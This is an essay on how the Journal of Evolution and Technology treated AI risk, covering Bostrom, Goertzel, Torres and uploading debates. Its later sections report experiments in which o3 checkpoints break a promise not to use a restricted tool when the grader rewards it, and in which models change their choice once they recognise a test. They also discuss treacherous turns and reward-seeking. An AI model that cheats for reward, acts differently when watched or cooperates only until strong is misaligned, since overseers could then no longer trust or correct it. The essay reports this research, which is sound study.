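# Artificial intelligence, the singularity and superintelligence in the Journal of Evolution and Technology

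## What is the Journal of Evolution and Technology, and what has it published on machine intelligence?

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (JET) is a peer-reviewed online journal about the future of the human species and whatever might come after it. It grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. The journal has always been small, and much of what it prints would be hard to publish elsewhere. It matters to the debate about dangerous AI because it published the philosopher Nick Bostrom's early work on how humanity might end, and later published several authors who thought Bostrom had drawn the wrong conclusions about machines.

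### From transhumanist newsletter culture to JEET

Bostrom and a fellow philosopher, David Pearce, founded the journal in early 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*. The World Transhumanist Association published it until November 2004, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) took it over and renamed it the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, according to the journal's *A Short History of the Journal*. It is now the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* (JEET), though the 2019 issues still used the previous name.

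Its five editors have been Bostrom, Robin Hanson, James Hughes, Russell Blackford and Mark Walker. *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology* (Blackford, 2014) lists Walker among the four editors before Blackford, who took over in January 2008. Walker is editor-in-chief again in 2026. JEET charges neither readers nor authors, and its peer review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, according to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *About the Journal*. Volume 36 opened in January 2026.

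The journal has historically accepted roughly 20% of submissions according to its own history, or roughly 25% according to IEET's *Publications*. Neither source gives the years its figure covers.

### A home for speculative work

Blackford wrote in 2014 that JET keeps to standards of scholarship and peer review like those of established academic journals, but accepts material that comparable journals might think too radical or speculative. It publishes serious critiques of transhumanism alongside "radical manifestos by transhumanists". His reason was that radical ideas should be on the record in their strongest form, so that both admirers and critics can examine them. He had been blunter in *JET news* (2013), where he called much of the journal's argument speculative and "somewhat 'out there'", and added that publishing such argument is the journal's purpose.

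Contributors also need not hold academic posts, as Blackford explained in his first editorial, *Celebrating our past, imagining our future* (2008). This part of the policy mattered just as much for papers on AI, because some of the people thinking hardest about human-level machines in those years worked outside universities or wrote about the subject in ways that didn't fit any section of a computer science journal. Ben Goertzel, who leads the open-source AI project OpenCog, published three papers in JET between 2012 and 2016.

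As the policy implies, these papers are mostly arguments with little data behind them, and the editors did not vouch for their conclusions.

### The vocabulary, and Bostrom's paper of 2002

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across very many domains. The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which self-improving intelligence changes the world too fast for humans to foresee what follows. Its best-known proponent, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicted that computers would match human thought in 2029.

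An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom coined the term in 2002, but Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the worry goes back to the end of the Second World War. Under this definition, a world in which everyone survives but progress stops for good counts as an existential catastrophe. For transhumanists, progress includes becoming something more than human, so they thought there was more to lose. This is partly why a movement so hopeful about technology took such an early interest in catastrophe.

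Two further terms concern avoiding such an outcome with AI. The control problem is Bostrom's term for the problem of controlling what a superintelligence would do. Friendly AI is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit, whether or not its manner is pleasant.

Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks: Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios and Related Hazards" appeared in JET in March 2002. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could come to a sudden end. The makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind, assuming its intellectual advantage gave it the power to do so. One such mistake would be to turn a subgoal into the overriding goal. In Bostrom's example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it sets about turning all the matter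 in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

The danger in this example requires only a goal that leaves out something people care about and enough power to pursue it. The machine has not malfunctioned and has no ill will towards anyone. Bostrom later generalised both conditions. His orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal might be, so an intelligent machine need not be good. His instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals would probably pursue some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Goertzel set out to answer this line of thought in 2015.

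### Counting words in military journals

Some of the journal's papers on machine intelligence addressed different questions from Bostrom's. In 2007, Woody Evans, a librarian, asked whether the armed forces were paying attention to the subject. In January 2008, Bill Hibbard wrote about the social contract that a "technology of mind" would call for.

In *Singularity Warfare*, Evans (2007) reasoned that a singularity would destabilise world politics, and that both states and insurgents would want to control whatever it produced. To find out whether military thinkers had noticed, Evans took five terms from the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ and searched for them in a full-text database of nearly 300 military and government periodicals. "Artificial intelligence" returned 2,563 hits, "biotechnology" 1,662 and "nanotechnology" 951. "Posthuman" returned 8 and "transhuman" 6, and ten of those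 fourteen were book reviews. Evans concluded that military thinkers and policy makers were ignorant of transhumanism.

The count could not establish that, because an officer can think hard about intelligent machines without using a small movement's name for itself. In *Singularity Terrorism*, Evans (2013) repeated the search and found that the two rare words together had risen from 14 hits to 15 ("hey, it's progress!"), while "artificial intelligence" had reached 4,655. Evans now judged that the military was well aware of the technologies and simply did not use the label. The rise is hard to interpret because the database had also grown, to 416 titles and another 288 sources such as speeches and reports.

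The 2013 paper also makes the bolder suggestion that armies might adopt the decentralised, networked structure of terrorist groups while refusing to attack civilians. Four months later, Evans (2013) qualified this idea in *Swarms Are Hell*, arguing that advanced weapons do not make an army transhuman, because transhumanism has an ethical side that conflicts with much of what soldiers would do with such weapons. The two word-count papers treat AI as one of several technologies that people may use against each other, and neither considers a machine with its own goals.

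### The "Minds and Machines" issue and the argument about uploading

Blackford's 2014 essay mentions a recent special issue on machine intelligence. The issue that fits this description in the Journal of Evolution and Technology's contents list is "Minds and Machines", volume 22, issue 1, which was published piece by piece between November 2011 and May 2013. Blackford edited it with Linda MacDonald Glenn, a lawyer at a bioethics institute in Albany, New York. Their call for papers, preserved in ISPR's *Call* (2011), used the working title "Expanding Human Boundaries: Cognitive Enhancement, AI and Mind Machine Mergers", which describes the published issue better.

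Most of the eleven articles are about altering people, including papers on memory enhancement, brain implants for children and whether cyborgs would still be vulnerable. Corry Shores, whose abstract appears in *minds and machines* (2011), proposed treating attempts to emulate a brain on a computer as philosophical experiments, because their success or failure would be evidence on questions such as whether the mind is an emergent phenomenon. Only one article, by Goertzel and Joel Pitt, is mainly about AGI safety. It lists nine ways to bias an open-source AGI toward friendliness.

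The two most closely related papers concern uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thought uploading would be irrational, while Walker, then between his two terms as editor, thought it could make sense.

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that nobody can be certain whether a computer can think, so a person deciding whether to upload has to bet. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a computer cannot think. He imagined himself in a room, following an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out in reply to those that come in. People outside would take the room for a fluent speaker, yet Searle would understand no Chinese, and he held that a computer is in the same position. Kurzweil thinks Searle is wrong. If Kurzweil is right, the person who uploads gains enormously greater powers, but if Searle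 is right, the procedure is suicide and leaves a machine that has the dead person's memories but no consciousness. Agar calls this Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument for betting on God.

Unlike Pascal's, this wager involves no infinite prize, so the odds matter. Let *p* be the probability that Searle is right. Let *L* be what a person loses by dying, and *G* the extra benefit of being uploaded over keeping a biological brain with whatever improvements it can take. Uploading is then worth it only if

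(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

Agar suggests that even someone who confidently sides with Kurzweil might put *p* at 20%. At that figure, *G* must be more than a quarter of *L*.

He then argues that *L* will be large and *G* small. By the time anyone can upload, medicine will probably have made lives very long, since uploading, unlike life extension, needs a finished science of the brain. A healthy person with centuries ahead would therefore have a great deal to lose, though Agar grants that someone dying of an incurable disease might reasonably take the chance. On the gain, he notes that most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the two are worth the same on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. Modest enhancement would likewise satisfy most of the desires people now have. Radical enhancement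 might even remove some of the desires they most value, such as the wish to look after their children.

Nor would it help to ask those who had already uploaded. They would insist that they were conscious whether or not they were.

The wager is good advice for a healthy person who is in real doubt, but it has much less force against someone who is nearly sure that Searle is wrong. At *p* = 1%, *G* need only exceed 1/99 of *L*, and it is hard to believe that vast intelligence and an indefinitely long life would be worth less than that. Agar replies that we should not be so sure when intelligent people honestly disagree. That is fair as a general rule, but it does not justify setting *p* at 20% or any other value, and the conclusion depends on that value.

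In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) takes up a question that Agar's wager leaves aside. If computers can be conscious and a scan can capture everything that matters in a brain, is the uploaded person you or a copy of you? Walker first offers thought experiments against the view that a person survives only as long as their body does. In one, you will have a massive stroke tonight that destroys much of your memory and intelligence. Aliens can make a perfect replica of you without the faulty arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Most of the people Walker asked would save the replica. In another, scientists discover that aliens have been replacing everyone's body each night for as long as there have been people. Walker thinks hardly anyone would conclude that they were born this morning.

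The obvious difficulty is that a scan could be loaded into a thousand robots, and they cannot all be the same person. Walker answers by distinguishing a type from its tokens. *Hamlet* is a type, and each copy of the play is a token, so the play survives even though Shakespeare's manuscript is lost. In the same way, uploading destroys the token and preserves the type, and a thousand robots would be a thousand tokens of one person. Walker agrees that losing the token is a real loss, but thinks that backup copies, sharper senses and a far more powerful mind could make it worth accepting.

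The comparison with *Hamlet* is less comforting than it looks, because a person stepping into the scanner has a stake in going on and a burned copy of a play does not. Walker's compromise also makes Agar's wager harder to refuse, because if the original token dies even when Kurzweil is right about computers, *G* has to make up for that death as well. The two papers are companions more than a debate. Walker mentions Searle's objection only to say that it is beyond his scope, and each author thanks the other for help.

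Agar ended by warning that AI research should "proceed with caution", and he saw little chance of a stable social compact between ordinary humans and uploaded minds whose powers kept growing. He took a different tone in his next contribution on AI, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar 2016), which answers Bostrom's suggestion that the threat of an unfriendly superintelligence should lead people to delay or rethink progress in AI.

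### Torres and the machine as culprit

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. That paper was one of five on superintelligence or on making AGI safe that JET published between November 2015 and August 2016. J. Gray Cox wrote about the ethics, teaching and law that might bias open-source AGI toward friendliness and wisdom. Goertzel disputed Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case, then wrote a second paper, on giving advanced AGIs human-like values. Phil (now Émile P.) Torres, whose paper came after Agar's, agreed with Bostrom.

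Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that scholars of existential risk had studied dangerous tools at length but had almost ignored the agents who might use them. A world full of doomsday weapons is safer than a world with only one if everyone in the first is gentle and the people in the second are warlike. Torres therefore asked who would press a doomsday button, and listed five kinds of agent: superintelligences, individuals with private grudges, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. The list leaves out most political terrorists and most states because they want to survive, and so would not deliberately exterminate humanity.

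Torres classed superintelligence as an agent, whereas other writers mostly treated it as a technology, because a system with at least human-level intelligence makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals. The rest of the argument comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. A machine whose only aim is to make paperclips needs atoms, so it would have a reason to use the ones in human bodies. Speed adds to the danger, since a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

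Torres added that even a friendly superintelligence might destroy humanity by accident. Torres pointed out that humans, the species with the most developed neocortex, also brought about climate change, mass extinction and nuclear weapons, and inferred that there is no strong link between intelligence and avoiding error.

This argument rests on a single species, and its example of climate change does not quite fit. Climate change comes from billions of people acting separately, many of them with decent reasons. It is better evidence of poor coordination than of clever agents misjudging things, and a lone superintelligence would have no one to coordinate with. The argument still supports the more modest point that a very powerful agent can do more damage with each mistake, however few it makes. Torres returned to the framework in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), a conference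 paper that Torres calls a reassessment.

### Since 2017

Joseph Corabi's "Superintelligent AI and Skepticism" (June 2017) offers an unusual reason for hope. Philosophers have never refuted the sceptic who asks how anyone knows that the outside world exists, but people get on with their lives anyway. Corabi suggested that a superintelligence might lack the psychological quirks that let humans do this, and might get stuck. The idea is ingenious, but a machine that acts on probabilities does not need to refute the sceptic first, and it would be rash to count on a superintelligence needing to.

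In 2019 the journal turned to what people might owe to machines. Soenke Ziesche and Roman Yampolskiy considered human minds that have moved into simulated worlds of their own. Those worlds would need other characters, and the two authors asked how to limit suffering among any who could feel it. Zachary Biondi applied the non-identity problem to machines. This is a puzzle about whether an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it.

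More recent papers deal with what sets humans apart from AI, or with AI that people already use. In the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Vol. 33 No. 2 (2023)* (2024), Cristiano Calì presents free will as a human capacity that AI cannot reproduce. The journal's *Vol. 36 No. 1 (2026)* (2026) includes C. D. Brewer's article on academic publishing in the era of ChatGPT, along with articles on AI-assisted surgery and on information security for small firms that use AI. No title in that issue mentions superintelligence.

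The main papers, in order of appearance:

| Date | Author | Question | Attitude to AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Bostrom | How might humanity come to an end? | Grave: a badly programmed superintelligence could kill everyone |
| June 2007 | Evans | Do military writers discuss transhumanism? | AI as one disruptive technology among several |
| January 2008 | Hibbard | What social contract will the technology of mind need? | Calls for new social arrangements |
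| November 2011 | Agar | Is it rational to upload your mind? | Cautious about AI research |
| November 2011 | Walker | Would you survive uploading? | Leaves the danger from AI aside; open to uploading |
| February 2012 | Goertzel and Pitt | How can developers bias open-source AGI toward friendliness? | Looks for ways to improve the odds |
| August 2013 | Evans | How should armies respond to terrorism and new technology? | Sees military uses as well as threats |
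| November 2015 | Cox | Can ethics, teaching and law make AGI friendlier and wiser? | Looks for ways to improve the odds |
| December 2015 | Goertzel | Are Bostrom and Yudkowsky right about superintelligence? | Thinks they overstate the danger |
| February 2016 | Goertzel | Can advanced AGIs take on human-like values? | Hopeful |
| February 2016 | Agar | Should the threat of superintelligence delay AI? | Against delay |
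| August 2016 | Torres | Who would destroy the world? | Grave: superintelligence is the greatest long-term threat |
| June 2017 | Corabi | Could sceptical doubt paralyse a superintelligence? | Finds a reason for optimism |
| October 2019 | Ziesche and Yampolskiy | How can we avoid harm to minds in other substrates? | Concerned with harm to digital minds |
| November 2019 | Biondi | Does the non-identity problem apply to machines? | Concerned with the ethics of creating machines |
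| Second issue of 2023 | Calì | Can AI reproduce free will? | Sees a limit to AI |
| January 2026 | Brewer | What does ChatGPT mean for academic publishing? | Concerned with AI already in use |

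## Why did Ben Goertzel think Bostrom and Yudkowsky overstated the danger?

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same main title, Goertzel (2015) accepted most of the premises behind the fear of advanced AI but thought the fear was exaggerated. He also discussed Yudkowsky's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, because he thought Yudkowsky had reached nearly all of Bostrom's main ideas first and had put them more bluntly. His main complaint was that both men showed a catastrophe was possible and then wrote as if they had shown it was likely.

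### What Goertzel grants

Goertzel reduces the position of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their institutes to six claims:

1. Known physics very probably allows superintelligence.
2. Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it.
3. Humans will usually find it very hard to predict what a self-improving superintelligence will do.
4. A human-level AGI that starts with friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up with different ones.
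5. A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely pursue goals that have little to do with human values.
6. This would quite likely end the human race, because the machine would have no more reason to care about people than builders have to care about the ants under a construction site.

Goertzel accepts the first four claims and part of the fifth, but mostly rejects the sixth. As he says, this puts him very close to Bostrom by the standards of 2015, when most people doubted even the first claim.

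The fourth claim is an odd one to attribute to Bostrom. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent will try to protect its goals from change, because it is unlikely to achieve a goal it no longer has. Goertzel himself reports this later in the essay. Much of their disagreement arises because Bostrom mostly worries about a machine that keeps a bad goal, while Goertzel doubts that a superintelligence would keep any goal for long.

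Goertzel expected human-level AGI within one to two decades, between 2025 and 2035, while the experts in the surveys that Bostrom cited put it around the middle of the century on average. He also expected a much shorter gap between human-level AGI and the singularity than the 16 years that Kurzweil allows. As of December 2026, the period Goertzel predicted has only just begun. AI agents can often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics, but no public system can yet do the full range of a person's intellectual work. Goertzel's forecast could still come true, and it already looks better than the surveys' mid-century average.

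### "In principle" and "a wide range"

Goertzel thinks the orthogonality thesis, that almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any goal, tells us very little, though he doesn't quite deny it. He writes that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He adds that "level of intelligence" has no agreed meaning, and that some kinds of mind may suit some kinds of goal much better than others. He would rather ask which goals are likely in the minds that will actually exist.

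The orthogonality thesis is meant to block an inference that many people find natural, from "this machine is extremely intelligent" to "this machine will be good". Anyone who relies on that inference needs to argue for it. Whether a bad outcome is likely is a separate question, and showing that it is takes further premises.

Goertzel comes close to making the inference himself. The standard illustration of the thesis, which Torres also used, is the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. In 2012 Goertzel debated a version with Mickey Mouse in place of the paperclips with Luke Muehlhauser, who then led Yudkowsky's institute. Goertzel thought a superintelligent mind was very unlikely to organise itself around "such an extremely stupid goal". But the goal is stupid only by the standards of someone who wants other things, and a paperclip maximiser has no other goal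 that making paperclips could interfere with.

Goertzel also had an argument that doesn't depend on calling the goal stupid. He argued that complex systems organise themselves, and that this process seems unlikely to produce a vast intelligence with an aim as simple as making paperclips. David Weinbaum, a researcher at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, similarly told him that competence and goals develop together and shape each other. This may well be true of humans. It would count against the paperclip goal, but it gives no reason to think that goals would develop towards kindness as competence grows.

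Goertzel has a different complaint about the instrumental convergence thesis, which he finds too vague. Bostrom says only that the same means would help across a "wide range" of final goals, and that a "broad spectrum" of agents would probably pursue them. Goertzel replies that this could cover 90 per cent of the minds that might plausibly exist, or 0.01 per cent, and that nobody knows enough to say which. He suspects that Bostrom is projecting human concerns onto machines, like a dog who assumes that every future super-dog will care chiefly about sex, meat and running around in fields.

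The comparison with the dog isn't quite fair, because the dog generalises from its own tastes, whereas Bostrom starts from what almost any task requires. A machine will usually do better at its task if it has energy and materials and nobody switches it off. Still, the missing number matters, because Bostrom's reasoning leaves open how hard a particular machine would pursue these things. A machine with a modest aim might achieve it long before it had any reason to take over anything.

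### Would machines that cling to themselves lose?

Most lists of instrumental goals include self-preservation. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any advanced AI would acquire a drive to preserve itself, because systems with such a drive are more likely to survive. Goertzel initially found this obvious but came to doubt it when he thought about it more.

Goertzel imagines two powerful AGIs in competition. System A is free to build any successor it can think of, while system B will build only one that counts as a continuation of itself. A can choose any successor that B can, so if the two are otherwise equal, A's best available successor is at least as powerful as B's and probably more so. The same reasoning applies to a system that insists on passing its goals down unchanged. Over many rounds, the winners should be systems that don't try to preserve their identity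 or goals and aim only to build the most powerful successor they can.

Goertzel doesn't think such a contest very likely, and offers the argument mainly to show that Omohundro's conclusion isn't inevitable. It does show that, but it gives humans little reassurance, because each round of building takes matter and energy, and nothing in the contest favours leaving any for people. If the argument works, powerful machines need not want to preserve themselves, but they would still want resources, which is what made the paperclip maximiser deadly. Goertzel suggests that advanced nanotechnology might create such abundance that minds stop caring about accumulation, but systems competing for power have no obvious point at which they have enough.

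### Minds that people build and teach

In 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea", using the old name of Yudkowsky's institute. In the essay he restates the idea in three steps. The first is that many possible minds would be far more powerful than humans and indifferent to them. The second is that the AGIs humans create, or their descendants, will be indifferent too. The third is that indifferent AGIs will probably do things that are terrible for people.

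Goertzel accepts the first step and thinks nobody can know about the third, since very advanced machines might go somewhere humans can't detect. He disputes the second. People at the institute often said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost surely not care about humans. Goertzel agrees that it quite possibly wouldn't, but argues that the first AGIs won't be picked at random. Engineers will build them, people will teach them and work with them, and whatever they become will develop from those beginnings.

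This is his best argument, and some of the evidence since then supports it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that score well. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in domains outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. But a benchmark can't settle why a model behaves well, which matters a great deal if the model may one day be strong enough to ignore the people who train it.

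Goertzel makes a similar argument about perverse instantiation, Bostrom's term for meeting a goal to the letter with disastrous results. For example, a superintelligence told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If it is forbidden to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. Goertzel agrees with Yudkowsky that human values are too complicated for any short formula, and concludes that it's a mistake to give a machine such a formula to maximise. He thinks a different kind of machine might absorb human values through long interaction with people, but admits that it could still learn the wrong lessons or turn on people anyway.

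As a point about design, this seems right. A modern language model has read an enormous amount of human writing and can easily tell a happy person from one whose face has been paralysed into a smile. But the leading laboratories also train these models heavily by reinforcement learning, and Bostrom's last example is a machine that pursues reward. Its goal is to maximise its future reward signal, so it short-circuits the mechanism and holds the signal at its highest value. If only systems that pursue reward have the fault, it matters a lot whether today's training produces such systems.

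### Open-ended intelligence

Goertzel bases these objections on a different idea of what intelligence is, called open-ended intelligence. He takes it from a 2015 paper by Weinbaum (also known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas.

Their account starts with many different agents that interact. The agents run into mismatches and resolve them locally, changing each other in the process. Some settle into integrated groups, whose members exchange information and which become distinct from their surroundings. These groups are new individuals, and the whole population reaches higher and higher levels of coordination. No goal given in advance directs this process, which Weinbaum and Veitas see in evolution, growing brains, slime moulds, beehives and human society.

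Goertzel thinks goals describe real minds badly, because people's goals shift all the time and have only a limited influence on what they do. He grants that a mathematician could probably fit a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, to the behaviour of any finite system, but he compares this to the epicycles that Ptolemy's followers kept adding to make their model match the planets' movements. His other example is a growing child, who gets better at reaching its goals but also becomes interested in fundamentally different things. Goertzel sees no room for this kind of change in a machine that must go on maximising what it started with.

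Goertzel does see a role for goals. In 1993 he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and he still finds that definition useful when building systems. His own project, OpenCog, has explicit goals in its design. He expects them to guide a real system without fully controlling it, and perhaps to serve as scaffolding that the system later leaves behind.

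Even if all this is true, it's hard to see why it should reassure us. Goertzel concludes in his abstract that on the open-ended view the dangers "no longer appear to loom so large". Yet natural selection is one of his main examples of open-endedness, and he calls it extremely cruel and wasteful. He also mentions the replacement of the dinosaurs by mammals. His theory describes how intelligence grows, but not what happens to the species that already exist. If a developing mind is as unpredictable as Goertzel believes, neither he nor Bostrom can be confident about how it will turn out.

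Weinbaum conceded more to Bostrom than Goertzel did. He agreed that forcing intelligent agents to follow rigid goals was very dangerous, but he blamed a narrow-minded science of intelligence rather than the technology.

### From possible to probable

Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book in the journal *Futures*, praised it as clearer and more rigorous than anything before it on the long-term risks of AI. Goertzel also admired the rigour, but thought it masked a less rigorous argument. He argued that the book's careful statements establish that doom is possible, while its choice of topics and phrasing suggest that it's probable. One of his examples is the title of chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", which has no hopeful counterpart in the book. He admits that Bostrom never says outright that AGI built in the ordinary way would probably kill everyone, so his criticism depends partly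 on the book's tone.

A little arithmetic helps to show where the two sides part. Suppose that someone builds a superhuman AGI, and that it can wipe out humanity only by being indifferent to it. Then

chance of extinction = chance that the AGI is indifferent × chance that its indifference is fatal.

In an invented example, a pessimist who puts the first chance at 80% and the second at 90% would multiply them to get 72%, while an optimist who puts them at 10% and 20% would get 2%. They use the same formula, but their estimates differ by a factor of 36, and the fact that extinction is possible refutes neither.

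The optimist's figure is still alarming, because a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 160 million deaths on average, not counting the generations that would never be born. Bostrom can say that the risk deserves serious effort even if doom is unlikely.

Goertzel's best reply is that AGI might also prevent disasters. Suppose, with more invented numbers, that engineered diseases and other new technologies have a 6% chance of ending humanity, and that AGI would cut this to 2%. For the optimist, this reduction of four percentage points would outweigh the 2% risk from AGI itself, but for the pessimist it would be far too small to offset a 72% risk. Goertzel thinks that AGI is fairly unlikely to kill everyone and has a good chance of protecting people from terrorists with advanced weapons (he has proposed an "AGI Nanny" for this purpose), but he gives no figures. He criticises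 Bostrom and Yudkowsky for using words like "probably" where they have only intuitions, though he acknowledges that his own view is also an intuition.

### Looking for treachery in weaker machines

The treacherous turn is the hardest of Bostrom's scenarios to test. In it, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes once it is strong enough to get its way, so its earlier good behaviour would not prove it was safe. Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely. He suggested that researchers study it in AIs below human level, to find out when agents tend to turn and whether their relationship with their makers affects this. Bostrom, by contrast, had expected trial and error to play only a limited part in solving the control problem.

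Researchers have now done some experiments close to what Goertzel had in mind. They study reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the process scoring its answers rewards, and acts on that. As long as that process rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeker and an honestly helpful model behave the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

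The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, makes two copies of a model and trains each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set the grader likes a certain style of code and users like the opposite style. In the other set the preferences are reversed. Then both copies get ordinary coding tasks. If *f* is one of the two styles, the grader gap is

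(rate of *f* when the grader likes *f* and users don't) − (rate of *f* when users like *f* and the grader doesn't).

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The opposition between the two parties is essential because, if the documents covered only the grader, a helpful model might adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users would like it too. The documents also don't describe how AI models behave, since the model might simply copy that behavior.

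The team applied the test to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that the public used. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. Comparisons that left the grader out, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed relatively little.

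A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
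|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to cheat. The 9% is striking because it shows how much of the model's honesty depended on its belief that honesty would score well.

The team checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward. On one coding style, that version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

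These results support Bostrom's most important point about a treacherous turn, that good behaviour under supervision can be a poor guide to behaviour without it. They also count against Goertzel's hope that perverse instantiation would be a problem only for crude designs. Yet his practical suggestion has held up well, because the experiment found the problem in a model far short of superintelligence. Finding such problems may get harder, as the paper includes examples of models that recognised a choice between user and grader as a test and picked the user for that reason. This is partly why the team changed the models' beliefs by training instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt.

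Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a participant in a research training course, tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers have published versions from before and after this stage of training. One failure on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it supports Goertzel's view that how people build and teach a machine makes a difference.

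Other researchers are trying to explain why training spreads some traits and not others. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which selection changes the average level of a trait according to how closely the trait is associated with success. In a toy experiment, reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait, which was not rewarded, spread when it tended to accompany high quality and declined when it tended to accompany low quality. If no available action showed the trait, training could not create it. Goertzel could cite this as evidence that trained minds are far from random draws, though Bostrom could also cite it as evidence that trainers may end up with traits they never asked for.

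*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, offers a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use it to test arguments like Goertzel's and Bostrom's, though the framework itself supports neither side. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that variety in training is one such pressure, because enough of it could make reward-seeking dominant even when reward-seeking started out very rare. If this holds for real models, it would count against Goertzel's hope that rich and varied experience would lead machines away from the narrow pursuit of reward.

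A reward-seeker may care only about its score on its current task, which gives it little reason to wait years for a chance to strike, as the AI does in the treacherous turn, or to conspire with other copies of itself. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which covers reward-seekers and similar systems, concludes that they are more likely to arise than classic schemers and easier to defend against, and that modest concessions would satisfy many of them. That is closer to Goertzel's expectations than to Bostrom's, at least for the near future, but Redwood thinks the risk of losing control would still be enormous for systems far beyond human ability.

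## How did Goertzel and his colleagues propose to make AI friendly to humans?

Goertzel's best argument against Bostrom was that people will build and teach the first AGIs, so they won't be random minds. The strength of that argument depends on how people build and teach them, which Goertzel had already written about. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) start by assuming that nobody can guarantee a friendly AGI. A proof would need new mathematics, a formal definition of friendliness and perhaps a formal description of the physical world. They aim instead to make new AI systems "significantly more likely than not" to be friendly, though they admit that nobody can estimate how far their methods would shift the odds.

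### The nine ways

Their recommendations are:

1. Build machines that can acquire every kind of ethical knowledge that humans use.
2. Teach them ethics through rich interaction, in steps that suit their stage of development.
3. Give them stable goals, arranged in a hierarchy.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with humans closely involved.
5. Link them tightly to the "Global Brain", the network of people, computers and the internet.
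6. Help people with opposed views to reach a deep consensus.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner, not later.

Goertzel and Pitt's ninth proposal is to start early, which seems out of place in a list of precautions. They reason that the same ideas will turn into working systems faster on the better computers of later decades, so an early start gives ethical theory more time to keep up. This works only if the early start doesn't attract money and talent that would speed up development.

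### Ethics in six kinds of memory

The first recommendation comes from psychology. Goertzel and Pitt match six kinds of memory to six parts of ethical judgement, and each kind of memory to a way of teaching:

| Memory | Part in ethics | Way of teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (events) | Judging a case by similar past cases | Acting out scenes |
| Sensorimotor (sensation and movement) | Feeling what someone else feels | Making something that gives the learner a similar experience |
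| Declarative (facts) | Reasoning about what is right | Language |
| Procedural (skills) | Good habits | Showing the learner what to do |
| Attentional (what to notice) | Noticing that a situation raises an ethical question | Pointing |
| Intentional (goals) | Deciding, for example, when an end justifies the means | Making one's own goals clear |
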